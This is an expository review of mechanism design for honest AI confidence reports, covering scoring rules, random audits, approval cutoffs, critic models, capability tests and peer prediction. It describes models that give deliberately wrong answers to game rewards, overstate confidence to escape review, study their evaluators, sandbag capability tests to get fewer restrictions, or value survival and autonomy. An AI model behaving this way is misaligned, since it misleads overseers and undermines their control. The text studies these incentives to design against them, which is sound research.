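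A calibration error of 0.03 does not show that a model's stated confidence helps users decide which answers to trust. A model that stated 62% for every answer would have an error near zero and give no such help. A better test is how often a right answer gets higher confidence than a wrong one, counting ties as half. The combined reward raised this from 50%, the level expected by chance, to 69%, so the model had learned only partly which of its answers were wrong. On the other datasets, stated confidence and accuracy still differed by about 20 percentage points, and the model sometimes gave high confidence to several contradictory answers.

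Tan and colleagues tested how models behave when the reward can favor deliberate errors. They trained a 3-billion-parameter model on four datasets under various rewards. With the Brier or logarithmic score alone, accuracy fell to almost zero on all four. They then kept the point for correctness but doubled the weight on the Brier score. Under that reward, a model that is less than 50% sure of its best answer scores higher on average if it gives a wrong answer with zero confidence. On the modified HotpotQA, accuracy fell from 63% to 53% on easy questions and from 21% to 10% on hard ones, which is consistent with the model giving up where it was least sure. Some responses read "Unknown", with a confidence of 0. Accuracy collapsed completely on one set of mathematics problems but hardly changed on another, so models don't always learn an exploit that the reward allows. With the Brier score at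 its original weight, accuracy nearly always stayed close to that of the model trained on correctness alone.

The logarithmic score is riskier here because it has no lower limit. If it is added to one point for correctness, a model that is less than about 65% sure of its answer can expect a higher score by answering incorrectly on purpose. Designers can reduce the logarithmic score's weight and stop the model from reporting confidences very close to 0 or 1.

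Training a model to obey a stated threshold was harder. He and his colleagues reproduced an earlier attempt that put *t* in the prompt and used the −*t*/(1 − *t*) penalty. Their model abstained about equally often whatever threshold the prompt stated. They traced this to the training algorithm, which samples several responses to each question, subtracts the group's average reward from each reward, and divides by the group's standard deviation. If a group contains only right and wrong answers, the division cancels the size of the penalty, so a 9-point penalty has the same effect on the model as a 1-point penalty. Only groups that also include an abstention preserve the difference, and these were rare.

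They removed the division, then scaled down the rewards at high thresholds so that the largest penalties wouldn't dominate training. Raising the stated threshold from 0.1 to 0.9 increased a 4-billion-parameter model's abstention rate from 19% to 49%, averaged over eight benchmarks. Accuracy among the answers it gave rose from 68% to 81%, still short of the 90% requested. On a set of obscure factual questions, accuracy fell short of the requested level by 38 points on average. The model had learned to respond to the threshold, but it often failed to identify the questions it couldn't answer correctly. A designer also has to check what the training algorithm does to a score, since the penalty in the earlier attempt was sound but a routine normalisation step removed most of its effect.

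Other researchers are extending the combined reward. *RL-ARC* (2026) also uses the model's stated confidence in its reasoning, and *Reaching Beyond the Mode* (2026) trains models to give a distribution over possible answers instead of a single answer.

### Checking only some of the reports

Checking a report can take a lot of work, such as an hour of an expert's time. The designer can instead check a random fraction ε of the reports, divide the score of each checked report by ε, and give the rest zero. A report that would have scored *S* now earns *S*/ε with probability ε, which is still *S* on average, so the agent's best report is the same as if the designer checked everything. *Strategic Calibration in LLM Multi-Agent Systems* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses this method to score AI agents that report how confident they are in their contributions to a shared task.

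Checking a smaller fraction ε of reports makes the scores noisier, because their variance grows roughly in proportion to 1/ε. Under the Brier score 1 − (*r* − *y*)², an honest report of 0.7 gets an average score of 0.79 whether the designer checks every report or one in twenty, but the standard deviation rises from 0.18 to 3.5. Overstating the probability by 0.1 lowers the average score by only 0.01, so a training algorithm would need far more examples to detect the difference. The designer can reduce the noise by using −(*r* − *y*)² instead. This lowers every score by one point before weighting and doesn't change the incentives, but the standard deviation falls to 1.2 because the zero for an unchecked report is now closer to the score a checked one would get.

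Zhou and colleagues fix the chance of a check before the reports come in. Suppose a designer instead checks reports above 0.8 twice as often, because confident errors are the most worrying, but forgets to halve their weight. Under the score −(*r* − *y*)², an agent with a belief of 0.9 expects −0.18 if it reports 0.9 and −0.10 if it reports 0.8, so it understates its confidence. The agent must also be unable to tell which reports the designer will check. If it can tell, misreporting the others doesn't change its score, and it has no reason to work on them.

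### When the guarantee holds

Under a strictly proper score, honest reporting is the best strategy for an agent that wants to maximise its expected score and has no outside stake, such as winning permission to act. Other goals can favour dishonest reports. If an agent only wants to reach a pass mark of 0.95 on a single Brier-scored forecast, and believes the event has probability 0.7, an honest report will fail because it scores at most 0.91. A report of 0.8 scores 0.96 if the event happens, so the agent believes it has a 70% chance of passing.

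The score also depends on the outcome that the grader records, which may be wrong. If a model is 50% sure of an answer and has learned that the grader accepts one wrong answer in five, the answer has a 60% chance of being marked right, so the model's best report is 0.6. The designer gets an honest forecast of the grader's mark instead of the model's confidence that the answer is correct. A model that can tell lenient graders from strict ones can gain by adjusting its reported confidence to each.

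Finally, the agent must not be able to influence the outcome. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) points out that John McCarthy stated this assumption in 1956, in an early paper on scoring forecasts. A prediction that affects what it predicts is called *performative*. For example, a widely trusted model might publish the probability *r* that a bank will fail, and depositors might react so that the true probability becomes 0.3 + 0.5*r*. A report of 0.6 would be accurate, since the true probability would also be 0.6, and its expected Brier score would be 0.76, where higher is better. But if the model reports 1, the true probability rises to 0.8 and the expected score to 0.80. The model scores higher by making an inaccurate prediction that also makes the bank more likely to fail, because a more predictable outcome is easier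 to score well on.

Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, call an accurate report of this kind a fixed point, meaning that it matches what the forecaster believes after making it. They show that the report with the highest expected score is generally not a fixed point. If an event has two outcomes and the forecast has limited influence, designers can construct scoring rules that make this report arbitrarily close to a fixed point. They prove that this is impossible with more than two outcomes. Chan (2022), in *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, also finds that strictly proper scores can reward manipulation, and proposes a simple class of rules that discourages it in a model where the user can audit the forecaster.

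If a forecast can affect the outcome only through the people who read it, the designer can keep it sealed until the event has happened. Sealing it doesn't help if the agent can affect the outcome in other ways. A coding agent that has predicted its patch will fail can make sure it does, much as the models Tan and colleagues trained gave wrong answers with zero confidence. In such cases the designer has to reward the good outcome as well as the accurate forecast, and by enough that the agent never scores higher by causing a failure.

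## When a report also decides selection, permission or deployment

Strictly proper scores guarantee honesty only when the agent has no outside stake, but designers often ask for a report because they intend to act on it. For example, a system might merge a coding agent's change without human review if the agent states at least 0.9 confidence that the change will work. If the agent gains anything by avoiding review, it has an outside stake.

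### The gain from crossing a cutoff

Suppose the agent receives η times its Brier score, plus a benefit *b* if the system merges the change. Exaggerating its confidence by *d* lowers its expected score by η*d*². If the exaggeration also takes it over the cutoff, it gains *b*. As Zhou and colleagues point out, exaggerating therefore pays whenever

*b* > η*d*².

With *b* = 0.04 and η = 1, an agent gains from any exaggeration under 0.2 that crosses the cutoff. An agent with a belief of 0.75 would report 0.9, giving up 0.0225 of its score to gain 0.04. Raising η to 4 halves the range to exaggerations under 0.1. This agent would then be honest, but one with a belief of 0.85 would still report 0.9, since it would lose only 0.01 by doing so. No finite weight on accuracy solves the problem completely, because an agent receives the full benefit at the cutoff and loses almost nothing for a small exaggeration.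 Agents just below the cutoff therefore always gain by crossing it.

Keeping the cutoff secret weakens the incentive to misreport but doesn't remove it, as Boutilier (2011) notes in *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts*. Suppose an agent with a belief of 0.75 thinks the cutoff is equally likely to be 0.8 or 0.9, with *b* = 0.04 and η = 1. Reporting 0.8 lowers its expected score by 0.0025 and has an even chance of gaining 0.04, which leaves the agent 0.0175 better off on average than reporting honestly. Reporting 0.9 lowers its expected score by 0.0225 and is sure to gain 0.04, so the average benefit is the same. If the agent could find out the cutoff, it would report exactly that number and be 0.0275 better off on average. The value of evaluator information is therefore 0.01, so secrecy gives the agent a new reason to study its evaluator.

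### The credibility trilemma

Approval doesn't have to depend on a sharp cutoff. Suppose a reviewer approves a report of *r* with probability *q*(*r*), and an agent with belief *p* puts weight w_C on its Brier score and w_A on approval. Leaving out terms that its report doesn't affect, the agent expects

−w_C(*r* − *p*)² + w_A *q*(*r*).

This is highest where its slope is zero, which gives

*r* = *p* + (w_A/2w_C) *q*′(*r*).

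If the reviewer approves with a probability equal to the stated confidence, *q*′ is 1 and the agent overstates its confidence by w_A/(2w_C). With w_C = 1 and w_A = 0.2, an agent whose actual confidence is 0.6 reports 0.7.

*The Behavioral Credibility Trilemma* proves that the problem is general. If a designer adds a smooth bonus *h*(*r*) to a strictly proper score, the total is strictly proper only if *h* is constant. When the agent reports its true probability *p*, the slope of the score is zero, so the slope of the total is *h*′(*p*). Unless *h*′(*p*) is also zero, the agent gains by reporting something other than *p*. A constant chance of approval would avoid this, but then the reviewer would be ignoring the report.

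A different scoring rule can reduce the exaggeration, but no strictly proper rule eliminates it. When the stake is small, the agent exaggerates less if the rule's curve bends more sharply at the agent's belief. In the example above, the logarithmic score would cut the exaggeration from 0.1 to about 0.05 at a belief of 0.5, and to about 0.02 at 0.9.

The trilemma concerns a developer who wants an agent that always chooses the most useful action, always states confidence that matches its chance of success, and never has to wait for permission. On some tasks, the most useful action has a chance of success below the cutoff for permission. The agent can propose that action honestly and accept a refusal, propose it with exaggerated confidence, or honestly propose an easier action that clears the cutoff, and each choice gives up one of the three aims. This follows almost directly from the definitions,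 since a cutoff is meant to stop some actions. The more useful finding is that scoring the agent for accuracy doesn't ensure that it will be honest and accept the refusal.

Ordinary calibration checks can miss the exaggeration. Suppose an agent succeeds on 95% of the easier half of its tasks and 75% of the harder half, and the cutoff for approval is 0.8. If it reports its overall success rate, 0.85, on every task, its calibration error is zero, yet it wins approval for all the harder tasks, which the cutoff was meant to exclude. An evaluator has to compare reports with success rates separately for each kind of task, which takes a lot of data. By the paper's bound, about 600 outcomes are enough to detect an overstatement of 0.1 with at most a 5% chance of a false alarm and at most a 5% chance of a miss. For an overstatement of 0.05, the bound is four times as high.

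A designer who knows the size of the stake can raise the cutoff to allow for exaggeration. Take *b* = 0.04 and η = 1 again, and suppose the designer wants to approve only changes with more than a 0.7 chance of working. With a cutoff of 0.9, agents with beliefs between 0.7 and 0.9 gain by reporting 0.9, and agents with lower beliefs don't. The designer approves the right changes, although many of the reports are false. This works only if the stake is the same for every task and not too large. To approve only changes with more than a 0.9 chance of working, the designer would need a cutoff of 1.1, which is impossible. Agents also still have to think about the evaluator, because they need to know where the cutoff is.

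The researchers tested the theory with Qwen-2.5-7B, a small open-weight model, on 100 arithmetic, factual and coding tasks. They sampled up to 32 answers to each task and calculated a confidence for each answer from the probabilities the model had assigned to its own words. In an earlier version they had asked the model for its confidence, but its stated confidence was nearly always 100%. A program then picked the answer with the highest total of Brier score and approval bonus, which was added if the answer's confidence reached the cutoff. The researchers tried six sample sizes, six bonus sizes, three cutoffs and five random seeds, for a total of 540 configurations.

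- With no bonus, picking the best of 32 answers halved the average squared error of the confidences, compared with taking a single answer.
- With the largest bonus, which had four times the weight of the Brier score, the error was 41% higher than with no bonus.
- On tasks where the model's success rate was below a cutoff of 0.7, 66% of the chosen answers had a confidence between 0.7 and 0.8, compared with 19% when the program had only one answer to choose from.

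These effects disappeared when the program picked answers at random, and they also appeared in two other model families. But the model itself was never subject to the incentive, because the program applied the formula, with access to the correct answers. The experiment therefore shows which answers such a score favours, but not that a model trained on the score would learn to exaggerate.

In theory, whether training leads to honest reports depends on how widely it explores. Under a sharp cutoff, a slightly higher report usually loses accuracy without winning approval, so a training method that tries only small changes can settle on honest reports. A method that tries a wide range of reports will sometimes cross the cutoff and reinforce the reports that crossed it.

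### Paying back the benefit

Boutilier studied experts who care about the decisions that follow from their forecasts. In one example, a mayor uses the chance of rain to decide whether to hold a ceremony in the park or rent a banquet hall, and the weather forecaster is related to the hall's owner. The remedy is to pay the forecaster a strictly proper score minus whatever the forecaster gains from the mayor's decision. The gain and the subtraction cancel, leaving only the score. In the coding example, the designer would subtract 0.04 whenever the system merges a change. Boutilier proves that, in this setting, every payment rule that makes the honest report the unique best one has this form.

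The designer can keep the cutoff secret, as long as they promise to subtract the benefit of whichever decision follows. An honest report is then best under every cutoff, so the value of evaluator information is zero.

The subtraction has to be accurate. If the true benefit is 0.04 and the designer subtracts 0.03, an agent can still profit from exaggerating by up to 0.1 when η = 1. Removing three-quarters of the benefit only halves the range of profitable exaggeration. If the designer subtracts 0.05, agents slightly above the cutoff will understate their confidence to avoid approval. Boutilier shows that the harm is limited. If the designer knows the benefit of each decision to within δ, an agent can never gain more than 2δ by misreporting. Agents who misreport enough to change the decision also have beliefs near the cutoff, where the two decisions are about equally good for a designer who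 has set the cutoff sensibly.

An agent may also be able to avoid reporting, perhaps by leaving the confidence field blank. To prevent this, Boutilier requires an honest expert's total payoff to be at least the benefit the expert would get from its preferred decision. The penalty −(*r* − *y*)², which reduces noise when the designer checks only some reports, fails this requirement because it is never positive. With 1 − (*r* − *y*)², an honest agent's expected score is at least 0.75, far more than the 0.04 it could gain at most by staying silent.

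### Charging an agent for displacing others

Zhou and colleagues consider agents that compete for a limited number of places, such as six agents that each offer evidence to a system that will read only two contributions. The system selects the agents with the highest stated confidence. Each agent then receives a payment

*T* = −*G* − *P* + (*z*/ε)(*xy* + η*S*).

- *G* is the benefit the agent gets from its selection, which the payment takes back, as in Boutilier's scheme.
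- *P* is the pivot charge, which measures how much the agent's presence costs the others. It equals the total value the other agents could have provided without this agent, judging by their own reports, minus the total they provide with it there.
- *z* is 1 if the platform audits the agent's contribution and 0 if it doesn't, and ε is the probability of an audit, so *z*/ε is the same weighting as for random checks.
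- *x* is the value of the place the agent receives (zero if it receives none), and *y* is 1 if its contribution turns out to be useful and 0 otherwise. Their product rewards useful contributions that the platform selected.
- η*S* is the weighted Brier score.

Suppose there is one place, worth 1. Agent A believes that its contribution has a 0.6 chance of being useful, and agent B has reported 0.7. If A reports honestly, B gets the place, and A receives neither a deduction nor a credit for usefulness. If A reports just over 0.7, it gets the place and a deduction of 0.7, the value that B would have provided, but expects a credit of only 0.6. It therefore expects to lose 0.1, plus about 0.01η of its score. As in a second-price auction, the rival's report determines the size of the deduction, and A's own report determines only whether it applies. Zhou and colleagues prove that honesty is the unique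 best report for each agent, whatever the others report.

Subtracting the benefit is enough for honesty when the designer knows the benefit exactly. The charge and the credit help when the designer's estimate is slightly wrong. Suppose that 0.05 of the benefit remains after the subtraction, and η = 1. Without the charge and the credit, A gains from overtaking B if it can do so by exaggerating by less than about 0.22. With them, A also loses the difference between its own belief and B's report when it overtakes B, so it gains only if that difference is less than about 0.05.

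Zhou and colleagues tested this in simulations where the agents maximised their payoffs and the designer's estimate of the benefit was off by 5%. With the charge and the credit, the system made the same selection as under honest reporting 46.5% of the time, compared with about 15% under compensation and scoring alone. The charge and the credit make the mechanism more tolerant of small errors, but the selection still differed from the one under honest reporting more than half the time.

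The mechanism also requires a lot of auditing. The platform has to audit some of the contributions it didn't select, or the agents that made them would have no reason to report honestly. In two simulated tasks, auditing a tenth of the contributions instead of all of them raised the variance of the payments about 15-fold and 30-fold. The proof assumes that each agent has finished its contribution before it reports, and the mechanism doesn't address collusion.

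### Randomising the decision

A decision can distort reports even when the agent doesn't care about the decision, because the decision may determine which reports anyone can check. Suppose the coding system scores only the changes it merges, using 1 − (*r* − *y*)². If an agent's belief is 0.75 and it reports that honestly, the system refuses the change and the agent gets no score. If it reports 0.9, the system merges the change and the agent expects a score of 0.79, so the designer has accidentally given it a reason to seek approval.

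*Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making* (Chen, Kash and colleagues, 2014) gives a subtler example. A company plans to invest in solar or wind power, whichever is more likely to be profitable according to the final forecasts. The current forecasts are two-thirds for solar and two-fifths for wind. The last expert to report earns points for improving these forecasts. She agrees about wind but thinks solar's chance is only one-third. If she says so, the company picks wind. She then earns nothing, because she didn't change the wind forecast and nobody finds out how solar would have done. If she reports her true view of solar but claims that wind has no chance, the company picks solar, and she expects to earn 2/9 of a point for correcting the solar forecast.

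The company can remove this incentive by giving each option some chance of selection, whatever the forecasts, and dividing the score for the option it picks by that option's chance. If it picks the favourite 95% of the time and the alternative 5% of the time, the score for a forecast about the alternative is multiplied by 20 when the company picks it. As with random checks, each forecast then affects the expert's average score as much as it would if the company tried both options.

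Chen and colleagues prove that a decision market, in which several experts revise a shared forecast in turn, can't make honesty strictly optimal unless every option has some chance of being chosen. The company must therefore sometimes make the investment it thinks is worse. It can make this as rare as it likes, but the rarer it is, the larger the scores must be when it happens. The coding system would likewise have to merge some changes that will probably fail. A safer approach is to run a random sample of the refused changes in an isolated test environment and score the forecasts against the results.

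There are also ways to avoid a random decision. Chen and colleagues show that a company that wants the highest expected profit can ask one expert to recommend an option. In *Eliciting Social Knowledge for Creditworthiness Assessment* (2021), several people report at the same time. None of them knows what the others will say, so each is unsure of the decision, and this uncertainty replaces the random choice. *Proxy Forecasting to Avoid Stochastic Decision Rules in Decision Markets* (2023) has experts forecast observable proxies for the consequences of each option, so that their scores don't depend on what the decision maker chooses.

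Randomising does little to reduce the effect of an outside stake, though. Chen and colleagues assume that the experts don't care which option the company picks. Suppose the coding system merged 95% of changes above the cutoff and 5% of those below it. Crossing the cutoff would still raise the agent's expected benefit by 0.9 × 0.04 = 0.036. That is enough to justify exaggerating by up to 0.19, compared with 0.2 without randomising.

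### Separating the reporter from the actor

A developer can also get the confidence report from a second model, a critic, that gains nothing from approval. The developer trains the acting model to do the task and the critic only to forecast whether the work will succeed. *The Behavioral Credibility Trilemma* shows that the critic then does best by reporting honestly. Unlike compensation, using a critic doesn't require the developer to know how much the actor values approval.

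The critic needs as much information about the work as the actor has, or its forecasts will be honest but inaccurate. Its Brier score may not reveal the problem, because typical errors of 0.1 worsen the score by only about 0.01. Errors of that size may still lead to the wrong decision on any task whose chance of success is within about 0.1 of the cutoff. The critic must also have no stake in the decision. It would acquire one if the developer started rewarding both models for the number of tasks they completed, and it might have one from the start if it were a copy of an actor that valued autonomy. Even with a good critic, the actor can still gain by learning what raises the critic's forecasts. It no longer has a confidence report to inflate, but it may shape the work itself to get a higher forecast.

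The paper also suggests handing tasks below the cutoff to a trusted human or a more capable model, while requiring the agent to report honestly. The useful work still gets done, but the suggestion assumes somebody can enforce honesty, which the scoring was supposed to achieve.

### Stakes the designer can't offset

Boutilier shows how to make honesty optimal for an agent with an outside stake, while *The Behavioral Credibility Trilemma* says that any approval rule that responds to the report will distort it. Both are right, because they give the designer different powers. In Boutilier's setting, the designer can charge the agent an amount that depends on the decision. In the trilemma, the designer chooses only the scoring rule and the approval rule, and the agent keeps whatever it gains from approval. If the designer could subtract that gain, w_A *q*(*r*), from the agent's payoff, the agent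 would no longer have a reason to exaggerate.

The right assumption for an AI system depends on where the stake comes from. During training, the developer decides what earns reward, so if a model earns reward for completing approved tasks, the developer knows the amount and can subtract it. Zhou and colleagues assume a benefit of this kind, which the platform controls, announces publicly and measures in the same units as its payments.

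A trained model might instead value autonomy or survival for its own sake. Nobody would know how many points it would accept in exchange for giving these up, and its score might not matter to it after training. Compensation and a pivot charge would then be unreliable, because both depend on the agent caring about changes to its score. A separate critic could still help if it didn't share the actor's goals.

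Without such payments, and with no limit on what agents might want, the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem shows that the only strategyproof way to choose among three or more attainable outcomes is a dictatorship. Suppose five AI reviewers vote on which of three plans to deploy, with ties going to whichever plan comes first in the alphabet. Two favour A, two favour B, and the fifth prefers C to B and B to A. If they all vote honestly, A wins. If the fifth predicts the other votes and votes for B, it gets its second choice instead of its last. Any other non-dictatorial rule that could select any of the three plans would also reward dishonest voting under some set of preferences, although a majority vote between just two plans is strategyproof. With a single agent, a strategyproof rule must give the agent its favourite among the outcomes its report could bring about. The designer can restrict those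 outcomes, but the agent chooses among them.

### Models that hide what they can do

A test of ability gives the designer firmer evidence than a report. A model can get a question wrong on purpose, but it can't solve a problem that is beyond it. Deliberately performing below one's ability on a test is called *sandbagging*. Bergemann, Koh and Morris (2026), in *Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control*, build a theory on this asymmetry, for agents whose abilities and goals are both unknown. A high score proves that a model has at least that much ability. A low score may come from a weak model or from a strong one that is hiding its ability. (This assumes that the model can't cheat. A model that finds the answer key can fake an ability it lacks.)

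Their main example can be pictured as an AI that decides how much of a program to rewrite. The right share, θ, is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, and only the AI knows it. If the AI rewrites a share *a*, the designer loses (*a* − θ)². The AI has a bias *b*, so it would like to rewrite θ + *b*. Its ability *c* is the largest share it can rewrite. The designer can't check afterwards whether the AI rewrote the right amount, but can cap the share at *k*.

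The cap matters only when θ + *b* is more than *k*. In those cases, θ lies between *k* − *b* and 1, so the right share minus the cap ranges from −*b* to 1 − *k*. The designer's expected loss is lowest when these differences average zero, which happens when *k* = 1 − *b*. For a bias of 0.25, the best cap is 0.75. If the AI could otherwise rewrite the whole program, this cap lowers the expected loss from 0.052 to 0.042. If the AI's ability is already below 1 − *b*, the designer doesn't need a cap.

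Now suppose the AI is equally likely to be a weaker or a stronger model. The designer knows how bias relates to ability and sets the cap according to the AI's test score. The table shows two such cases.

| Relation between ability and bias | Weaker model | Stronger model | Best caps the designer can enforce |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abler model is less biased | Ability 0.8, bias 0.4, ideal cap 0.6 | Ability 1, bias 0.1, ideal cap 0.9 | 0.6 for a low score, 0.9 for a high score |
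| Abler model is more biased | Ability 0.8, bias 0.1, ideal cap 0.8 | Ability 1, bias 0.4, ideal cap 0.6 | 0.71 for any score |

When the more capable model is also less biased, the test lets the designer do as well as if each model's ability and bias were public. The more capable model gets more freedom, through a looser cap, by passing a harder test, so it gains nothing by hiding its ability. The less capable model would also benefit from the looser cap, but it can't pass the harder test.

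When the more capable model is also more biased, the designer wants to give it the tighter cap. But if a high score brings a cap of 0.6 and a low score a cap of 0.8, the more capable model will fail the test on purpose. The designer's expected loss is then 0.049, compared with 0.042 if both models showed their true ability. The designer can remove this motive only by making the cap for a high score at least as loose as the cap for a low one. The best such policy gives both models the same cap, *k*, with (1 − *k*)² equal to the average squared bias. That average is 0.085 here, so *k* is about 0.71 and the expected loss is 0.047. The designer could have set this cap without running a test, so there is no benefit in eliciting the model's ability.

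Bergemann and colleagues prove both results for a continuous range of abilities. They also consider bias that rises with ability and then falls. In that case, the best policy gives a range of models of middling ability the same cap and allows more freedom to models that prove able enough to be trusted.

These results depend on knowing how bias changes with ability, which developers don't know for real models. The results also assume that a strong model can hide its ability perfectly. A technique that exposes hidden ability would restore some of the test's value, and Bergemann and colleagues mention one that adds a little noise to the model. With several agents, a designer could also score each one on its reports about the others.

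The case where the more capable model is more biased resembles current practice. Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI all have policies that require stronger safeguards before they deploy models with certain dangerous abilities. Under such a policy, a low score may benefit a model whose goals favor deployment or fewer restrictions. An evaluator can treat a high score as evidence of ability if the model didn't cheat, but when a low score would bring more freedom, the evaluator needs separate evidence that the model used its full ability.

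## Scoring answers that nobody can check

A strictly proper score compares a report with an outcome, but some questions have no outcome that anyone can observe. For example, nobody will find out whether a rejected research proposal would have worked. *Peer prediction* instead scores an answer by its statistical relation to other agents' answers. If two reviewers read the same proposal carefully, their opinions should be related, and a designer can reward that relation without knowing who is right.

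### Why paying for agreement fails

Suppose two AI reviewers, A and B, judge whether research proposals are sound or flawed. The table shows how often each pair of honest opinions occurs.

| | B thinks it sound | B thinks it flawed |
|---|---|---|
| A thinks it sound | 60% | 15% |
| A thinks it flawed | 15% | 10% |

The simplest scheme gives each reviewer one point when their verdicts match. Suppose that out of every 100 proposals, A thinks 25 are flawed, and B agrees on only 10 of those. When A thinks a proposal is flawed and expects B to be honest, it expects 0.4 points for saying so and 0.6 for calling the proposal sound. B is in the same position. If both call every proposal sound, they always get the point, while honest reviewers would match only 70% of the time. The funder then doesn't learn which proposals the reviewers think are flawed, which is the information it most needs.

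### Subtracting agreement between different tasks

Anirban Dasgupta and Arpita Ghosh proposed a fix in 2013 for questions with two possible answers. *Informed Truthfulness in Multi-Task Peer Prediction* (Shnayder, Agarwal and colleagues, 2016) extended it to questions with more than two. The basic version has three steps.

1. Give each reviewer several proposals in random order, with at least one in common.
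2. Pick a proposal that both reviewed, and add a point if their verdicts match.
3. Pick a second proposal that A reviewed and a third that B reviewed, and subtract a point if those verdicts match.

The subtraction removes the agreement that would occur even if the reviewers had looked at different things. Here is the average score under several strategies, where a "reversed" reviewer calls sound proposals flawed and flawed ones sound.

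| Reviewer A | Reviewer B | Match on the same proposal | Match on different proposals | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | Honest | 70% | 62.5% | 0.075 |
| Always "sound" | Always "sound" | 100% | 100% | 0 |
| Coin flip | Coin flip | 50% | 50% | 0 |
| Always "sound" | Honest | 75% | 75% | 0 |
| Reversed | Honest | 30% | 37.5% | −0.075 |
| Reversed | Reversed | 70% | 62.5% | 0.075 |

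Constant and random answers now earn nothing. A also has a reason to report the less common opinion. When A thinks a proposal is flawed, an honest B calls that proposal flawed 40% of the time but calls other proposals flawed only 25% of the time. A therefore gains 0.15 points on average by saying "flawed" and loses 0.15 by saying "sound". This scoring works only if the reviewers can't tell which proposals the designer will use for which comparison.

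With more than two possible answers, exact matching can fail again. On a five-point scale, a grader who gives an essay a 1 has reason to expect a 1 or a 2 from the other grader, so both can gain by reporting 1 whenever they think the grade is a 1 or a 2. Shnayder and colleagues checked 325,523 peer assessments from online courses. The condition that rules out this kind of merging held for about a third of the questions with three possible grades, and for none with more. Their rule counts two answers as a match if they occur together more often than they would by chance, so a 1 and a 2 can match and graders have no need to merge them. The designer has to know which pairs of answers occur together this often, or estimate them from many reports.

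### How much each guarantee demands of the agent

Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser introduced peer prediction in 2005 with a weaker guarantee. In their scheme, the designer knows how the reviewers' opinions are related and uses each reviewer's verdict to forecast the other's. For example, the designer forecasts a 40% chance that B will say "flawed" if A says "flawed", and a 20% chance if A says "sound". The designer then scores A's forecast with a strictly proper scoring rule. If B is honest and A thinks a proposal is flawed but says "sound", the forecast is 20% when it should be 40%, and A loses 0.04 on average under the Brier score.

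Honesty is therefore an equilibrium, but only one of several. If both reviewers always say "sound", each is forecast to have a 20% chance of saying "flawed" but never does, so each scores 0.96, compared with an average of 0.82 for honest reviewers. A has to work out which equilibrium B is playing before it knows what to report.

Dražen Prelec's *Bayesian truth serum* (2004) doesn't require the designer to know how participants' opinions are related. It asks each participant for an answer and a prediction of how often others will give each answer, then rewards answers that are more common than predicted. For example, a reviewer who thinks a proposal is flawed might expect 40% of the others to agree, but expect reviewers who think it sound to predict only 20%. The average prediction would then be below 40%, so the first reviewer expects "flawed" to be more common than predicted. The original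 proof needs an unlimited number of participants, though later versions work with small groups. Honesty is again an equilibrium, so each participant still relies on the others being honest.

The multi-task rule of Shnayder and colleagues gives a stronger guarantee. No combination of strategies scores higher than honesty by everyone, and any strategy that ignores the task scores strictly lower. Honest reviewers no longer have a higher-scoring equilibrium to look for, but A's best answer still depends on how B reports. Suppose A thinks B is equally likely to be honest or to have read the rating scale backwards. Without more information, A expects to score zero whether it reports honestly or reverses its answers. If A could find out which way B read the scale, it would match B's convention and score 0.075, so the value of this information is 0.075.

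Kong (2019), in *Dominantly Truthful Multi-task Peer Prediction with a Constant Number of Tasks*, makes honesty a dominant strategy. For questions with two answers, the rule needs at least four tasks, which the designer splits into two sets. For each set, the designer counts how often each pair of verdicts occurs and calculates

(both "sound") × (both "flawed") − (only A "sound") × (only B "sound").

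This number is the determinant of the table of counts. Its average is positive if the reviewers tend to agree, negative if they tend to disagree, and zero if their answers are unrelated. A's payment is the product of the numbers from the two sets. If B has the scale backwards, both averages change sign and their product stays the same, so A gains nothing by copying the mistake. If A calls half the flawed proposals sound, each average halves and A's expected payment falls to a quarter.

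Kong also proves that if at least one peer with a related opinion is honest, honesty is strictly better than any other strategy except a consistent relabelling of the answers. The proof requires that the tasks look alike in advance, that agents don't communicate, and that each agent uses the same strategy on every task. *More Dominantly Truthful Multi-task Peer Prediction with a Finite Number of Tasks* (2021) looks for other practical rules with this property, and *Peer Prediction with Heterogeneous Tasks* (2016) deals with tasks that are not alike.

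Under Kong's rule, A has no reason to study B when choosing what to report. A may still have a reason to study B when deciding how hard to work, because the proof assumes that forming an opinion takes no effort. If B is answering without reading, A earns zero on average even if it reads every word, so it can save effort by finding this out first. The payments are also very noisy. With four proposals in the example above, the payment to an honest reviewer is zero more than 97% of the time and averages about 0.006. A training algorithm would learn little from such payments unless each one covered many more tasks.

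These guarantees mostly concern average payments, which may not be what an agent cares about. *Information Elicitation by Ordinal Agreement* (Chen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) studies agents that rank items and earn more when their rankings agree with a peer's. If the peer is honest, then under a broad class of models of how people form rankings, an honest ranking is at least as likely as any other to reach any given payment. An agent that only wants to reach a pass mark would then have no reason to misreport.

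All of these schemes work only if each agent's opinion is related to whatever the designer scores it against. One of the AI-assisted research methods in *Theorist Toolbox* (2026) tried to use peer prediction to get honest grades. Its internal reviewer rejected the attempt because the scheme scored each grader against a statistic independent of what that grader had observed. A grader could therefore do at least as well by giving everyone the same grade.

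### Peer prediction with language models

Two essays or summaries almost never match word for word, so a designer needs another way to measure how they are related. In *Let's Measure Information Step-by-Step*, Robertson and Koyejo (2025) ask a second model, the critic, whether two responses come from the same source. The score is the share of same-source pairs that the critic recognises, minus the share of different-source pairs that it mistakes for same-source pairs. This is the multi-task rule with the critic's judgement in place of an exact match.

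They tested it on ten datasets covering translation, summarisation and peer review. For each dataset, they prompted GPT-4o-mini to follow about 30 strategies, some faithful to the source and others lazy or deliberately misleading. The same model served as the critic and, for comparison, as a conventional judge that picked the better of two responses.

- The critic's scores separated the good-faith strategies from the others by more than half a standard deviation on all ten datasets. The judge managed this on nine when it could see the source and on four when it couldn't.
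- On translation and summarisation, a pair of faithful responses outscored a pair containing one problematic response 70–77% of the time, where chance would give 50%. On peer reviews, the figure was only 54%.
- When the researchers disguised summaries of Reddit posts with odd capitalisation, padding or inserted patterns, the critic's figure stayed between 71% and 76%. The judge's fell to between 54% and 67%, even with the source.

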